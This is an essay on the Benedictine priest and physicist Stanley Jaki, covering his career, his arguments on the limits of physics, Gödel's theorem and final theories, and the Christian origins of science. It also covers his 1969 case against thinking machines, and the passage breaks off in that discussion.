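# Stanley L. Jaki: his career, his account of science, and his case against thinking machines

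## Who was Stanley Jaki, and how did a theologian become a historian of physics?

Stanley L. Jaki (1924–2009) was a Hungarian-born Benedictine priest with doctorates in theology and physics. He taught at Seton Hall University in New Jersey from 1965 until his death and wrote more than forty books, most of them on the history of science and its relation to Christian belief. His best-known claims are that physics has limits that physicists themselves have acknowledged, and that science became a lasting enterprise only in the Christian culture of medieval Europe. He also argued in *Brain, Mind and Computers* (1969) and in a long 1988 lecture that no machine can think.

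Jaki trained first as a theologian. He turned to physics at thirty, by his own account to find a proof of the existence of God. He published research on radioactive gases in the soil, then gave up laboratory work for library research.

### Theology in Hungary, Rome and Pennsylvania

Jaki was born on 17 August 1924 in Győr, in north-western Hungary, according to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' notice of his death (2009). A profile on the Templeton Prize's website, *Celebrating 1987 Templeton Prize Laureate Stanley Jaki* (Cocove, 2023), gives his birthplace as Gyulafehérvár (now Alba Iulia, Romania) and credits him with a physics degree from Budapest. Both details conflict with the older biographies and are almost certainly mistakes.

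According to Mauro's obituary (*In Memoriam*, 2009), Jaki attended the Benedictine school in Győr from 1934 until he entered the order in 1942. He spent the war years at its Hungarian mother house, the Archabbey of Pannonhalma, and took his solemn vows in 1944. By 1947 he had finished his undergraduate studies in philosophy, theology and mathematics, and he moved to Rome for a doctorate at Sant'Anselmo, the Benedictines' own university. A Benedictine bishop ordained him in Assisi in 1948.

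Jaki wrote his dissertation on ecclesiology, the branch of theology concerned with the nature of the Church. According to the foreword to the English edition of his *New Trends in Ecclesiology* (1957), a chance remark in 1949 drew him to the subject, and his teacher Cipriano Vagaggini insisted that he write on its modern trends, and in French. Jaki defended the thesis in November 1950 and received the degree the next month. Herder published it in Rome in 1957.

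Its argument is historical. From the Reformation onwards, Catholic theologians wrote about the Church mostly to defend it, so they concentrated on what their opponents denied: its visible organization, its offices and its sacraments. In the nineteenth century, Johann Adam Möhler in Germany and John Henry Newman in England began to write about it as a life in which believers take part. Jaki traced this newer approach through Protestant and Orthodox authors, the renewed study of the Bible and the early Christian writers, and the systematic theology of his own day. He welcomed it, but he warned against a vague mysticism that neglects the visible institution, and he would not join in mocking the older theologians. The Jesuit reviewer Riudor (1958), in *Nuevas tendencias en Eclesiología*, admired the erudition and found the judgements mostly fair. But he thought Jaki was too hard on the older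 manuals, and he objected that a theologian must establish by argument that Christ founded a Church before describing its inner life.

The thesis had nothing to do with physics, but Jaki used its method again in his later books. He collected what a long line of authors had written on a question and based his conclusion on what he found.

Hungary was Communist by then, and his order would not let him go back. According to Seton Hall University's *Father Stanley L. Jaki, O.S.B*, it sent him to teach at St Vincent College in Latrobe, Pennsylvania, instead. From 1951 he lectured there on systematic theology, which sets out Christian doctrine as an ordered whole. He also took the college's courses in American history, literature, mathematics and the sciences, because he needed American recognition for his Hungarian studies. He earned a bachelor's degree in 1954, which allowed him to apply to graduate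 school in physics.

### The plan for a proof

Jaki (1972) explained why he wanted to do so in *Brain, Mind and Computers*, an article that shares its title with his book on computers. He recalled that his lectures for 1952 had to deal with the essence, existence and attributes of God, and that the idea "seized" him that year to construct a watertight proof of God's existence from modern physics and astronomy. Looking back, he called this "brashness itself", though perhaps natural in a scholar still in his twenties.

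Jaki lost his voice after he had his tonsils removed in December 1953 and suffered two major haemorrhages within weeks. His throat specialist advised him not to speak. He taught in a seminary and sang or recited the monastic prayers for hours each day, so this ended his working life as he knew it. He did not recover effective use of his voice for about ten years. In the autumn of 1954 he entered the graduate school of Fordham University in New York, hoping to have the proof by the time he earned his doctorate.

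When Jaki won the Templeton Prize in 1987, newspapers made much of this accident. He encouraged them, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Loss of His Voice Helped to Win Science-Faith Prize, Monk Says* that the "surgical mishap" had given him time to write and think. But in his 1972 account, the plan for a proof came more than a year before the operation, so he already had a reason to study physics when losing his voice gave him the time. He was recalling these events after twenty years, for an audience of fellow Christians in science, and his account may be neater than what happened. Seton Hall's biography gives a milder but compatible version of the motive, saying he had realized that a theologian needs a background in science to treat the scientific questions theology raises.

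### Radon and thoron

At Fordham he worked under Victor Hess, who had won the 1936 Nobel Prize for discovering cosmic rays. On balloon flights in 1911 and 1912, Hess found that the ionization of the air, meaning the number of its molecules that carry an electric charge, increased with height. Most physicists had expected it to decrease, because they attributed it to radioactivity in the ground. Hess concluded that radiation was arriving from above.

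Near the surface the ground does matter, because radioactive gases seep out of it, and Hess was still studying these gases in his Fordham years. In *Radon, Thoron, and their decay products in the atmosphere*, Hess (1953) reported measurements made in the garden of the university's seismic station between October 1949 and July 1950. He let outdoor air into a large evacuated chamber and measured the ionization. Jaki's thesis extended this work to the soil.

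Radon and thoron are two forms of the same radioactive gas. Radon comes from the decay of uranium and has a half-life of almost four days. Thoron comes from thorium and has a half-life of under a minute, so it decays before it can travel far. In *A study of the distribution of radon, thoron, and their decay products*, Jaki and Hess (1958) set out to measure both gases just above the ground and below it, and to relate the results to the weather.

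They measured the gases indirectly. When an atom of either gas decays, it leaves behind an atom of a solid element, usually with a positive charge. Jaki and Hess attracted these atoms to the inner surface of an aluminium cylinder charged to −600 volts, then used the radioactivity of the deposit to estimate how much gas had been present. They carried out 239 experiments between 16 November 1956 and 7 May 1957.

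They found that the amount of either gas near the surface depends mainly on how dry the ground is. The concentration of radon kept rising with depth as far down as they measured, while that of thoron seemed to peak at about 75 centimetres. They estimated that radon escapes into the air at a mean rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ curie per square centimetre per second, or roughly a thousand atoms from each square metre of ground every second. Their paper also contained the first published data on the passage of thoron from soil to air.

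This was careful, modest work in geophysics, unrelated to theology. Jaki made the measurements himself through a New York winter, so he had practical experience when he later wrote about what physical measurement can and cannot do.

The year of his physics doctorate is uncertain. Seton Hall, Mauro and the Gifford Lectures' *Stanley L. Jaki*, which has the fullest dated list of his posts, all give 1957. Fordham's entry for the dissertation, *Radon, Thoron, and their Decay Products above and within the Earth's Surface* (Jaki, 1958), gives 1958. Jaki wrote that he received the degree "four years later" than the autumn of 1954, which also points to 1958. That year is therefore better supported, though he may have finished the work in 1957.

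### What he concluded in California

Jaki now had his degree, but he still lacked the proof he was looking for and still could not teach. He had also begun to see that his question had a long history. The Catholic Telegraph's *Father Stanley Jaki* (2009) reported that he had founded Woodside Priory with six other Hungarian priests in Portola Valley, California, next door to Stanford, and kept its books from 1957 to 1960. From 1958 to 1960 he studied the history and philosophy of physics at Stanford and Berkeley.

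He wrote in 1972 that he got his answer there, which was that nobody can build a watertight proof of God, or a refutation, on the data and conclusions of physics, for reasons that lie in the method of physics itself.

The 1972 article does not explain those reasons beyond calling the method quantitative. Jaki explained them in *Means to Message* (1999), which Reedings' *236 Stanley Jaki* quotes at length. He called science "a superb tool for handling things", because all things have quantitative properties, but of no help in understanding anything else about them. If physics deals only in quantities, then no result of physics can establish or contradict the existence of a creator, which is not a quantity.

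Jaki gave up only the idea of proving God's existence from physics. He still believed, as Thomas Aquinas had, that reason can reach God by philosophical argument from the natural world, and he defended that kind of natural theology for the rest of his life. He admitted that others had stated his conclusion about physics long before him. But he thought it still lacked detailed documentation in the words of the best physicists of every age, since readers would believe physicists about the limits of physics sooner than a priest.

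That task required a historian, so Jaki became one and from then on worked in archives. A second motive appears in his intellectual autobiography, *A Mind's Matter* (2002), where he complained that scientists who demanded the utmost care with data in their own field were careless with historical facts.

### Princeton, Seton Hall and the honours

In 1960 he moved to Princeton, where he was a visiting fellow in the university's programme in the history and philosophy of science until 1962. He spent the next three years writing *The Relevance of Physics*, his first major book on science, which the University of Chicago Press published in 1966. He was so busy with it in 1962 that he turned down an American publisher who wanted an English version of his theology thesis.

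Seton Hall's physics department hired him in 1965. His voice was still weak, and the university gave him little teaching (one seminar a week, according to Mauro) and left him free to write. He spent the academic year 1966–67 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (the Templeton Prize's *Stanley L. Jaki* extends this to 1968) and lived in or near the town for the rest of his life, mainly for its libraries. Seton Hall made him Distinguished University Professor in 1975. According to Crisis Magazine, he later declined a chair at Harvard out of loyalty to Seton Hall.

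Jaki won the Lecomte du Noüy Prize for *Brain, Mind and Computers*, probably in 1970. The Gifford Lectures' biography and the foreword to his thesis both give that year, though some accounts give 1969, the year the book was published.

The other is the Gifford Lectures, a series on natural theology that Lord Gifford endowed in his will at four Scottish universities. Edinburgh invited Jaki in 1973. The lectures' archive dates his two courses to the academic years 1974–75 and 1975–76, as does the library record of the resulting book, *The road of science and the ways to God* (Jaki, 1978). The original publisher's text, reproduced on the Vatican Observatory's page *The Road of Science and the Ways to God*, gives 1975 and 1976. His later publisher, Real View Books, gives 1974 and 1975 on its own page of the same title. Each publisher seems to have picked one calendar year from each academic year.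 Reedings gives 1976–77, which is wrong.

The main honours, mostly as the Gifford Lectures biography lists them, are these:

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Lecomte du Noüy Prize; Olbers Lecturer, Bremen |
| 1974 | Honorary doctorate, Central Michigan University |
| 1974–76 | Gifford Lecturer, University of Edinburgh |
| 1977 | Fremantle Lecturer, Balliol College, Oxford |
| 1980 | Hoyt Fellow, Yale University |
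| 1981 | Macdonald Lecturer, University of Sydney |
| 1983 | McDermott Lecturer, University of Dallas |
| 1986 | Honorary doctorate, Steubenville University |
| 1987 | Templeton Prize |
| 1988 | Honorary doctorate, St Anselm's College |
| 1988, 1989 | Farmington Institute Lecturer, Oxford |
| 1989 | Honorary doctorates, Marquette University and St Vincent College |
| 1990 | Honorary member, Pontifical Academy of Sciences |
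| 1991 | Honorary doctorates, Fordham University and Seton Hall University |
| 1992 | Forwood Lecturer, University of Liverpool |
| 1997 | Széchenyi Medal, Hungary |

Jaki was sixty-two and had published twenty-one books when he won the Templeton Prize, which the investor John Templeton founded to reward progress in religion. The prize brought him $365,200 and his widest public notice. He published about as many more books over the next two decades, and in the late 1990s he returned to writing about the Church and Newman, the subjects of his first thesis.

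In the spring of 2009 Jaki lectured in Rome, at the headquarters of the Pontifical Academy, and stopped in Madrid on the way home to see friends. He died there of a heart attack on 7 April, aged eighty-four. The Academy's notice gives the date as 8 April, but Seton Hall, the Gifford Lectures and the obituaries all give the 7th.

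## What did Jaki claim about physics and the origin of science?

In *A Mind's Matter*, quoted by Reedings, Jaki listed the theses he had defended in his work on science. He held that exact science has limited relevance outside its own field, that Christian belief in creation was crucial to the rise of science, and that scientific method depends on the same theory of knowledge as the classical proofs of God's existence. He treated each of these claims most fully in a separate book: *The Relevance of Physics* (1966), *Science and Creation* (1974) and *The Road of Science and the Ways to God* (1978). He also held that the mind is distinct from matter, which became the basis of his writing on computers.

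### The limits of physics

Jaki began the 604-page *The Relevance of Physics* with the ways physicists have pictured the world: as an organism in antiquity, as a machine from the seventeenth century, and as a pattern of numbers in the twentieth. He then discussed their search for the smallest parts of matter, the edge of the cosmos and perfect precision. In the second half he compared physics with biology, metaphysics, ethics and theology, and attacked scientism, the belief that the scientific method is the only route to knowledge.

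Jaki's main argument extends to other subjects the conclusion he had reached about God in California. Physicists succeed by confining themselves to measurement, and Jaki (1999) later called science in this sense "synonymous with measurements". Duties and purposes have no length or weight, so physics cannot absorb the disciplines that deal with them.

Jaki supported this mainly by quoting physicists on their own subject, including confident predictions that later discoveries overturned. In *The Role of Faith in Physics*, a lecture from the year after the book, Jaki (1967) recalled that in 1871 Lord Kelvin expected an all-inclusive physical theory. Within thirty years physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the quantum of energy. In the early 1930s they took the proton, neutron and electron for the basic particles of matter. In the 1950s most of them believed in a system of about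 thirty-four particles. By 1967, Jaki remarked, the best established property of fundamental particles was "that none of them is fundamental".

Jaki also argued that physicists rely on metaphysics even while they mock it. *JASA Book Reviews for June 1971* (Neidhardt, 1971) repeats some of his examples of this mockery. James Clerk Maxwell described the metaphysician as a physicist "disarmed of all his weapons", and Ernest Rutherford accused a philosopher friend of talking "hot air" all his life. Jaki contrasted these remarks with statements by Max Planck, Albert Einstein, Arthur Eddington and Willem de Sitter that scientists must believe in an orderly nature before they can study it, a belief de Sitter called "prescientific".

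The quotations are good evidence that physicists have repeatedly mistaken the physics of their own day for its final form. They are weaker evidence about what physics can never do, since physicists can be wrong about its limits as well as its completion. In a sympathetic study, *Historia de la ciencia y teologia natural*, Artigas (1981) granted that Jaki's examples are convincing illustrations rather than proofs, and held that his philosophy had separate support.

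The physicist Richard Schlegel welcomed the book in *Physics Today* but thought Jaki had left something out. Schlegel argued in *Illusory absolutism* (1967) that if physics and metaphysics are connected, as Jaki himself insisted, the content of physics must affect our whole outlook, including ethics and theology. This is right, but it is compatible with most of Jaki's position. Evidence that the universe is billions of years old led many Christians to read Genesis differently, but it did not enable them to settle theological questions by measurement.

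A harder problem with the argument is that something physicists cannot measure may still depend on things they can. A melody has no weight, yet every performance of it consists of vibrations in the air. Biology is therefore the most doubtful of Jaki's cases, since by 1966 biologists had explained much of heredity chemically. Jaki needed a further argument to show that some part of life or thought does not depend on matter, and in 1969 he tried to supply one for the mind.

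### Gödel and the final theory

According to the Vatican Observatory, Jaki's best-known contribution to science is his argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems against a "theory of everything", a single set of laws from which all of physics would follow. He first made the argument on pages 127–129 of *The Relevance of Physics*.

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published the theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine could check every proof. Both theorems apply to systems that are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from the axioms, and that contain enough of the arithmetic of whole numbers. The first theorem is that in any such system, some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor disproved. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

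To prove the first theorem, Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. A proof of that sentence would lead to a contradiction, so a consistent system has none, and the sentence is true but unprovable there. To rule out a disproof as well, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 how to do without it. The second theorem follows because mathematicians can carry out this reasoning inside the system, where a proof of the system's own consistency would yield a proof of the unprovable sentence.

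Jaki reasoned that a physical theory is a mathematical structure, and that every advanced one contains arithmetic. Gödel's theorem shows that no such structure contains a proof of its own consistency. Jaki concluded that no final theory could be necessarily true, at least in its mathematical part. He put this cautiously in 1966, writing that the theorem casts "the shadow of judicious doubt" on the physicists' quest (quoted in Neidhardt, *The Open-Endedness of Scientific Truth*, 1983).

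More than a hundred periodicals reviewed the book, and Jaki complained in *A Late Awakening to Gödel in Physics* (2004) that no reviewer had noticed these pages. He also recalled a conference at Gustavus Adolphus College in Minnesota in October 1976, where the particle physicist Murray Gell-Mann promised an audience of two thousand a final theory of fundamental particles within three months, or certainly within three years. Jaki, who was on the panel, replied that Gell-Mann could never be sure the theory was final, because of Gödel's theorem. Gell-Mann asked, "Whose theorem?" and Jaki had to spell the name. A month later, a member of another audience told Jaki that Gell-Mann was now lecturing that Gödel's theorem made it impossible to formulate a final theory. Jaki thought this was wrong too, since physicists could formulate such a theory but could not know rigorously that it was final. The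 story rests on his memory of events nearly thirty years earlier. He did not claim to be the first to make the argument, and mentioned a book from the early 1960s whose title he had forgotten.

Other writers have drawn a stronger conclusion. Neidhardt quoted with approval the claim that anyone who wonders whether physicists have found all the fundamental laws can be sure that at least one more remains. Gödel's theorems do not imply this. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, each square on a grid is either on or off, and a rule of a few lines fixes the next state of every square. The rule is the complete physics of the grid. Yet no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether that pattern will eventually die out, and every consistent set of axioms leaves some such questions undecided. A physicist could likewise have all the basic laws and still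 be unable to derive all their consequences.

Backreaction's *Unpredictability, undecidability, and uncomputability* (2020) dismisses the theorem as irrelevant to scientific practice, because one can always add an axiom that settles the undecided statement. The enlarged system will have other undecided statements, but physicists need their theories only to match what they observe, and they can choose their axioms accordingly.

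Jaki's claim was narrower than Neidhardt's. He granted that physicists might find a theory that explained every known phenomenon, and denied only that they could know it to be final or necessarily true. This is reasonable, but Gödel's theorems do little to support it. Arithmetic may be necessarily consistent even though its consistency can't be proved within arithmetic. A proof of consistency also wouldn't show that a physical theory had to be true, because many different theories are consistent and we can tell only by observation which of them fits the world. Jaki added that, apart from Gödel, no theory could guarantee that nobody would ever discover something new, and this older, simpler point is enough to support his conclusion.

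John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, drew only a general lesson from the theorem. He said in an interview, reproduced in The Duhem Society's *Polkinghorne on Jaki* (2009), that it "provides a significant check to grandiose claims" about theories of everything.

### One birth and several stillbirths

In *Science and Creation*, Jaki asked why science became a lasting enterprise in only one place. Several ancient civilizations had able mathematicians, patient astronomers and inventive engineers. He called their failures to sustain science "stillbirths", and he thought they had a common cause. In a passage that Biblical Christian Worldview quotes, he wrote that all these cultures held "a pantheistic concept of the universe going through eternal cycles". Pantheism identifies God with the world.

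Jaki thought that such beliefs discouraged science. People who see the world as a living or divine being will explain a falling stone by what the stone wants, as many Greeks did, and will have little hope of finding a law. Those who think everything recurs for ever have little reason to expect lasting progress. Aristotle, by contrast, believed that nature is rational, but he also thought that the heavens had to be as they are. According to Mulloy's *Fr. Stanley L. Jaki on Science as a Pathway to God*, Jaki argued in the Gifford Lectures that this let Aristotle suppose he could work out basic truths about the world without extensive observation.

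Jaki argued that Christian doctrine removed each of these obstacles. A rational Creator would make an orderly world, so there would be laws to find. A free Creator could have made a different one, so the world is contingent, and people must observe it to learn its laws. Because the Creator is distinct from everything created, the heavens are no more divine than the earth. In *The Relevance of Physics* Jaki had already credited John Philoponus, a sixth-century Christian philosopher, with concluding that the same kind of matter and the same laws exist everywhere. Because Christians believe that God became man once, at a particular date, they think of time as a line with a beginning and an end.

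In 1925, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead told American audiences that modern science grew from the medieval belief in a rational God. Jaki thought Whitehead should have added that the founders of science had written the same thing themselves.

Jaki's most important medieval example was Jean Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century. Aristotle had held that a moving body needs something to push it at every moment, and that the air does this for a thrown stone. Buridan answered that the thrower gives the stone an impetus, which increases with the stone's speed and the amount of matter in it, and lasts until air resistance and the stone's weight overcome it. He then suggested that God could have given the heavenly bodies their impetus at the creation, and that they would still be moving without any further push because nothing resists them. Jaki saw this as a decisive step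 towards the law of inertia, and he attributed it to Buridan's belief that the world had a beginning. Buridan's idea still differed from inertia, because he thought of impetus as a cause that keeps a body moving, while in Newton's physics steady motion needs no cause.

Jaki owed this reading to Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist and Catholic who used Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks to trace his forgotten medieval predecessors. Duhem had blamed the failure of Greek science on belief in divine heavens and eternal recurrence. Jaki called him a "kindred mind" and extended his explanation to other cultures, including India and China. Jaki was indignant at how historians had treated Duhem. George Sarton of Harvard, a leading historian of science, reviewed the first volume of Duhem's *Le système du monde* and, by Jaki's account in Mulloy, never mentioned Duhem again.

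Historians of science now generally accept that medieval scholars did serious work on motion, and many accept that Christian belief encouraged it. They are much less willing to call that belief the cause of science. Noah Efron set out their case in an essay for *Galileo Goes to Jail* (2009), a collection on myths about science and religion. He agreed that Christianity deeply influenced modern science, but pointed out that Europeans also built on Greek, Islamic and other learning, and that trade, exploration and technology shaped their work.

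Jaki's description does not fit the Greek evidence well. He wrote that the flame of Greek science was "alive only for a few generations", but Ptolemy completed his great work on astronomy in the second century AD, some five hundred years after Eudoxus devised the first geometrical models of the planets. For China, Jaki relied on Joseph Needham, a Marxist historian who blamed feudalism for the absence of modern science there but also pointed to the early loss of belief in a personal divine lawgiver. Needham's volumes also record centuries of productive Chinese astronomy and engineering, which Jaki's term "stillbirth" describes badly.

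Islam is the most serious difficulty for Jaki's account, because Muslims also believe in one Creator, a contingent world and a history that runs from creation to judgement. In the eleventh century Ibn al-Haytham did careful experiments in optics, and Ibn Sina held, three centuries before Buridan, that a thrower gives a projectile a lasting inclination to move. Jaki replied that Muslim theologians such as al-Ghazali attributed every event directly to God's will, which left no room for laws of nature, while Muslim philosophers accepted Aristotle's view that the world could not have been otherwise. In *The Savior of Science* he added that Christians had a further reason to expect order, because they believed that God created the universe through Christ, the divine Logos or Word. Following St Athanasius, Jaki held that such a universe must be fully logical.

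This does separate Christianity from Islam, but it doesn't explain why Latin Europe had a scientific revolution and Byzantium didn't. The Christians of Constantinople recited the same creed and could read the Greek scientists in the original. Something besides the doctrine, such as the universities or the arrival of Arabic learning, must have made a difference in Latin Europe.

Polkinghorne accepted that belief in creation had influenced the birth of science but would not follow Jaki in calling it "indispensable" to fruitful science, then or now. The Duhem Society, a blog that defends Jaki, replied that he had never thought science still needed Christian belief, because science, once born, can sustain itself. It also complained that Polkinghorne had ignored the stillbirths. The first reply is fair, but it leaves Jaki with a claim about a single event. Science succeeded once and failed many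 times, in cultures that differed in hundreds of ways besides religion, so the historical record can show that belief in creation helped, but not that science would never have arisen without it.

### Realism and the proofs of God

Jaki made a different claim about later science. He thought scientists still needed the view of knowledge that had gone with belief in God, even if the belief itself faded. He argued for this in his twenty Gifford Lectures, ten on the period from the Greeks to the end of the nineteenth century and ten on the twentieth.

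This view is moderate realism, which comes from Aristotle and Aquinas and holds that the mind knows real things directly and grasps what is general in them. Jaki also called it methodical realism. Aquinas's proofs of God's existence depend on it, because they begin with ordinary things that change and need not have existed, and infer a cause that does not change and must exist. Jaki thought scientists reason similarly when they infer a hidden order from what they observe. Neither inference works if the mind knows only its own sensations, as David Hume held, or imposes its own order on them, as Immanuel Kant held. Jaki therefore expected philosophers who rejected the proofs to give accounts of science that would have ruined it if scientists had followed them, and he went through Hume, Kant, John Stuart Mill and others to show that they had.

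Jaki's main modern examples were Planck and Einstein. Both were drawn in their youth to positivism, which in the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach's version holds that scientific laws are economical summaries of sensations. In 1900 Planck found he could derive the correct formula for the radiation of a hot body only if energy came in separate packets, or quanta. This contradicted the physics he had learned, and he looked for every possible fault in his derivation. According to Jaki, Planck could accept the result because he believed nature is orderly whether or not the best science of the day can express its order.

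Einstein's theory of relativity looked more favourable to the positivists, since it makes measurements of space and time depend on the observer. But Einstein stressed that the laws of nature and the speed of light do not depend on the observer. In a passage that Jaki quotes, he wrote that all natural science rests on the belief that the world exists whether or not anyone perceives it. Some positivist philosophers pressed him to say that experimental data had prompted his theories. Jaki, quoted by Mulloy, says that Einstein refused and told them that every true theorist was a tamed metaphysician, however pure a positivist he thought himself.

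The two men are strong evidence against the idea that physicists only summarize data, but weaker evidence that creative science requires realism. Einstein credited his reading of Hume and Mach with helping him give up absolute time. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg deliberately based the new quantum mechanics on observable quantities alone, and Niels Bohr defended an interpretation of it that Jaki detested. The Duhem Society points out that Jaki rejected Bohr's philosophy, not the theory. But physicists who did not share Jaki's realism still created one of the most successful theories in science.

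Realism also did not lead Planck or Einstein to the God of the classical proofs. Einstein accepted that the world is real and intelligible but went no further. Planck denied believing in a personal God, though after the Nazis executed his son he wrote to a friend about his faith in "the Almighty and All-Good". Jaki commented that such words were logical only if God was in some way personal. Besides realism, the proofs require the premise that whatever might not have existed must have a cause, and a reason why the chain of causes has to end.

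Jaki insisted on proof of God's existence. When Polkinghorne and others preferred to speak of "pointers" to God, he asked what use a pointer was if it did not point with certainty.

### Reception and tone

According to the Templeton Prize, its judges singled out Jaki's historical work and said he had offered the world a reinterpretation of the history of science. At the ceremony, the philosopher Anthony Kenny praised him for documenting the debt of science to religion, but also reminded the audience that religious people and institutions "have often blocked the free inquiry of the experimenter".

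Jaki also wrote histories of astronomy on the darkness of the night sky, the Milky Way and the origin of planetary systems. He published three studies of Duhem, translated cosmological works by Kant, Johann Heinrich Lambert and Giordano Bruno, and wrote about Newman and G. K. Chesterton.

Even sympathetic readers have complained about Jaki's polemics. In the 2004 essay on Gödel, he called the astronomer Fred Hoyle "the village atheist of the scientific community". He wrote that the physicist Paul Davies, who won the Templeton Prize eight years after Jaki, deserved pity for calling a book *The Mind of God*, not a prize for progress in religion. Jaki could be as hard on fellow Catholics. *Stanley L. Jaki's Critique of Physics* (1982) notes his "especially negative criticism" of the Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan.

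Richard Liddy, a theologian at Seton Hall, took up that quarrel at a 2015 congress on Jaki's work. He traced the tone to a "naïve" version of Aquinas's theory of knowledge that Jaki had inherited from the French historian of philosophy Étienne Gilson. Liddy argued that Catholics who hold it cannot communicate with people who start from other theories of knowledge, and he recommended Lonergan's method of dialogue instead. Paul Haffner, president of the Stanley Jaki Foundation, defended Jaki's approach at the same congress. He argued that the social, political and economic conditions that produced modern science were themselves products of Christian belief informed by Jaki's realism. That would answer historians who point to other causes only if Haffner could show it for each cause, and the Greek and Arabic books that medieval scholars translated are an obvious exception.

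## Why did he write about computers, and what did he argue in 1969?

Jaki had planned to discuss the mind in a chapter of *The Relevance of Physics* titled "Physics and Psychology". In a 1994 interview, translated in *On the anniversary of Father Jaki's birth* (2011), he recalled that the publisher would not add the chapter because the book was already so long. He started a separate book a year later. The subject led him to the question of an artificial brain, and the omitted chapter became *Brain, Mind and Computers*.

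At least one reader has traced the change of plan to *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), in which the information scientist Mortimer Taube attacked the idea of thinking machines. Jaki did not mention Taube in the interview or in the 1972 article that summarizes the book. He may well have read Taube, but the publisher's refusal is enough to explain the second book.

Herder and Herder published Jaki's 267-page book in 1969, and Gateway Editions reprinted it in 1978 with a new introduction. Jaki added a fifth chapter to the original four for the third edition, which came out in 1989 and has 316 pages. He had already replied to the artificial intelligence researchers of the 1970s and 1980s in *Language, Logic, Logos* (Jaki, 1988).

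Jaki recalled that the book won the Lecomte du Noüy Prize three months after it came out. Pierre Lecomte du Noüy was a French biologist who lost his Catholic faith as a student and returned to religion during the Second World War. His widow set up the prize fund to reward authors whose work illustrated a conversion like his. The prize is therefore weak evidence of what philosophers or computer scientists thought of the book.

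### What Jaki set out to show

Jaki's opponents were physicalists, who hold that matter and its physical laws can explain everything about the mind. He was a dualist, who believed that the mind or soul is not material. But he wrote in 1972 that he had not tried to produce "a resounding proof" of dualism. He wanted to show that the physicalists had not proved their claims, and to dispel the impression that every serious investigator had given up on the soul. He thought such impressions mattered, and pointed out that everybody believed for two centuries that the universe was a clockwork mechanism, though nobody ever proved it.

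He also thought the outcome mattered a great deal. If people are only mechanisms, he saw no basis for inalienable individual rights and no hope of life after death. When a younger Catholic theologian told him that dualism was outmoded, Jaki asked whether the man would still exist after he was cremated and his ashes were scattered in the nearby river.

According to Jaki, a physicalist who relies on computers has to defend four claims: that computers think, or at least provide a model of thinking; that the brain works like some known mechanism; that psychologists can describe mental life in quantities; and that reasoning consists of combining fixed units of meaning. He gave each claim a chapter.

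### What the makers of computers thought

The first chapter is largely a history of the computer, from the calculating machines of Blaise Pascal and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, through the work of Charles Babbage and Lord Kelvin, to that of Vannevar Bush, Howard Aiken and John von Neumann in the twentieth century. According to Jaki, all of these men denied outright that computers think, and modern writers on thinking machines had kept quiet about their denials.

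Leibniz supports Jaki's view. In the *Monadology* (1714), he imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk around in, like a mill. A visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Pascal was less dismissive, writing in the *Pensées* that his adding machine produced effects closer to thought than anything animals do, though he saw no sign of a will in it.

Jaki was especially indignant about the treatment of Babbage. He wrongly credited Babbage with building the first modern digital computers in the 1820s. Babbage finished only a small model of his Difference Engine in that decade, and he never completed the programmable Analytical Engine he designed in the 1830s. But Jaki was right that historians should read Babbage's *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), a work of natural theology, alongside the engineering. In it, Babbage imagined an engine that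 counts by ones from 1 to 100,000,001 and then starts to follow a different rule. An observer would think the change broke the engine's law, although the maker had arranged it from the start. Babbage argued that God could have arranged miracles in the same way. Jaki complained that Philip and Emily Morrison's standard anthology of Babbage's work mentioned this argument only in a footnote and reprinted an appendix instead.

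All the foresight in Babbage's example belongs to the maker. But when Babbage explained in his memoirs how his engine carried digits from one column to the next, he wrote of "teaching" it to foresee, probably as a figure of speech. Babbage's collaborator Ada Lovelace would have supported Jaki's case better. She wrote more bluntly in 1843 that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything.

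Von Neumann is harder to claim for Jaki's side. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death, he compared neurons with electronic components and concluded that the brain must use a different and less precise language than that of mathematics. This is a good reason not to take the computers of the 1950s as models of the brain. But von Neumann was still trying to describe the brain as another kind of computing machine, as a physicalist would want.

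Alan Turing held the opposite view from Jaki. He described a universal computing machine in 1936 and designed one of the first electronic computers after the war, yet Jaki's 1972 list omits him. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Jaki's statement that "all the great creative contributors" to computers disagreed with the physicalists is therefore false.

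Even if everyone on the list had agreed, that would have done little to settle whether machines could think. An engineer who builds a machine learns how its parts work, but whether such parts could ever produce thought depends on what thinking is. Most of the men Jaki named were also judging from machines that did little besides arithmetic.

### Brain, psychology and language

In the second chapter Jaki argued that brain research had repeatedly disappointed the physicalists. Nobody had found the units of memory in the brain or explained how it stores and retrieves them, and he wrote in 1972 that ignorance on these points was "complete". This was an exaggeration, because researchers already knew of a part of the brain that people need for making new memories, though they could not say how it worked. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner had described a patient who could no longer form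 lasting memories of events after Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The patient still remembered much of his earlier life.

Jaki was right that no physiological explanation of consciousness was in sight. He cited Charles Sherrington, the leading neurophysiologist of the first half of the century, who thought scientists would need another four hundred years to find one. In 1940 Sherrington had called belief in an immortal soul, as a claim about nature, "an irrational blow at the solidarity of the individual". Twelve years later, a few days before his death, he told his former student John Eccles that for him the only reality now was the human soul. Jaki got the story from Eccles. The remark is moving, but Eccles took it as a statement of religious conviction, and it is not evidence about the physiology of consciousness.

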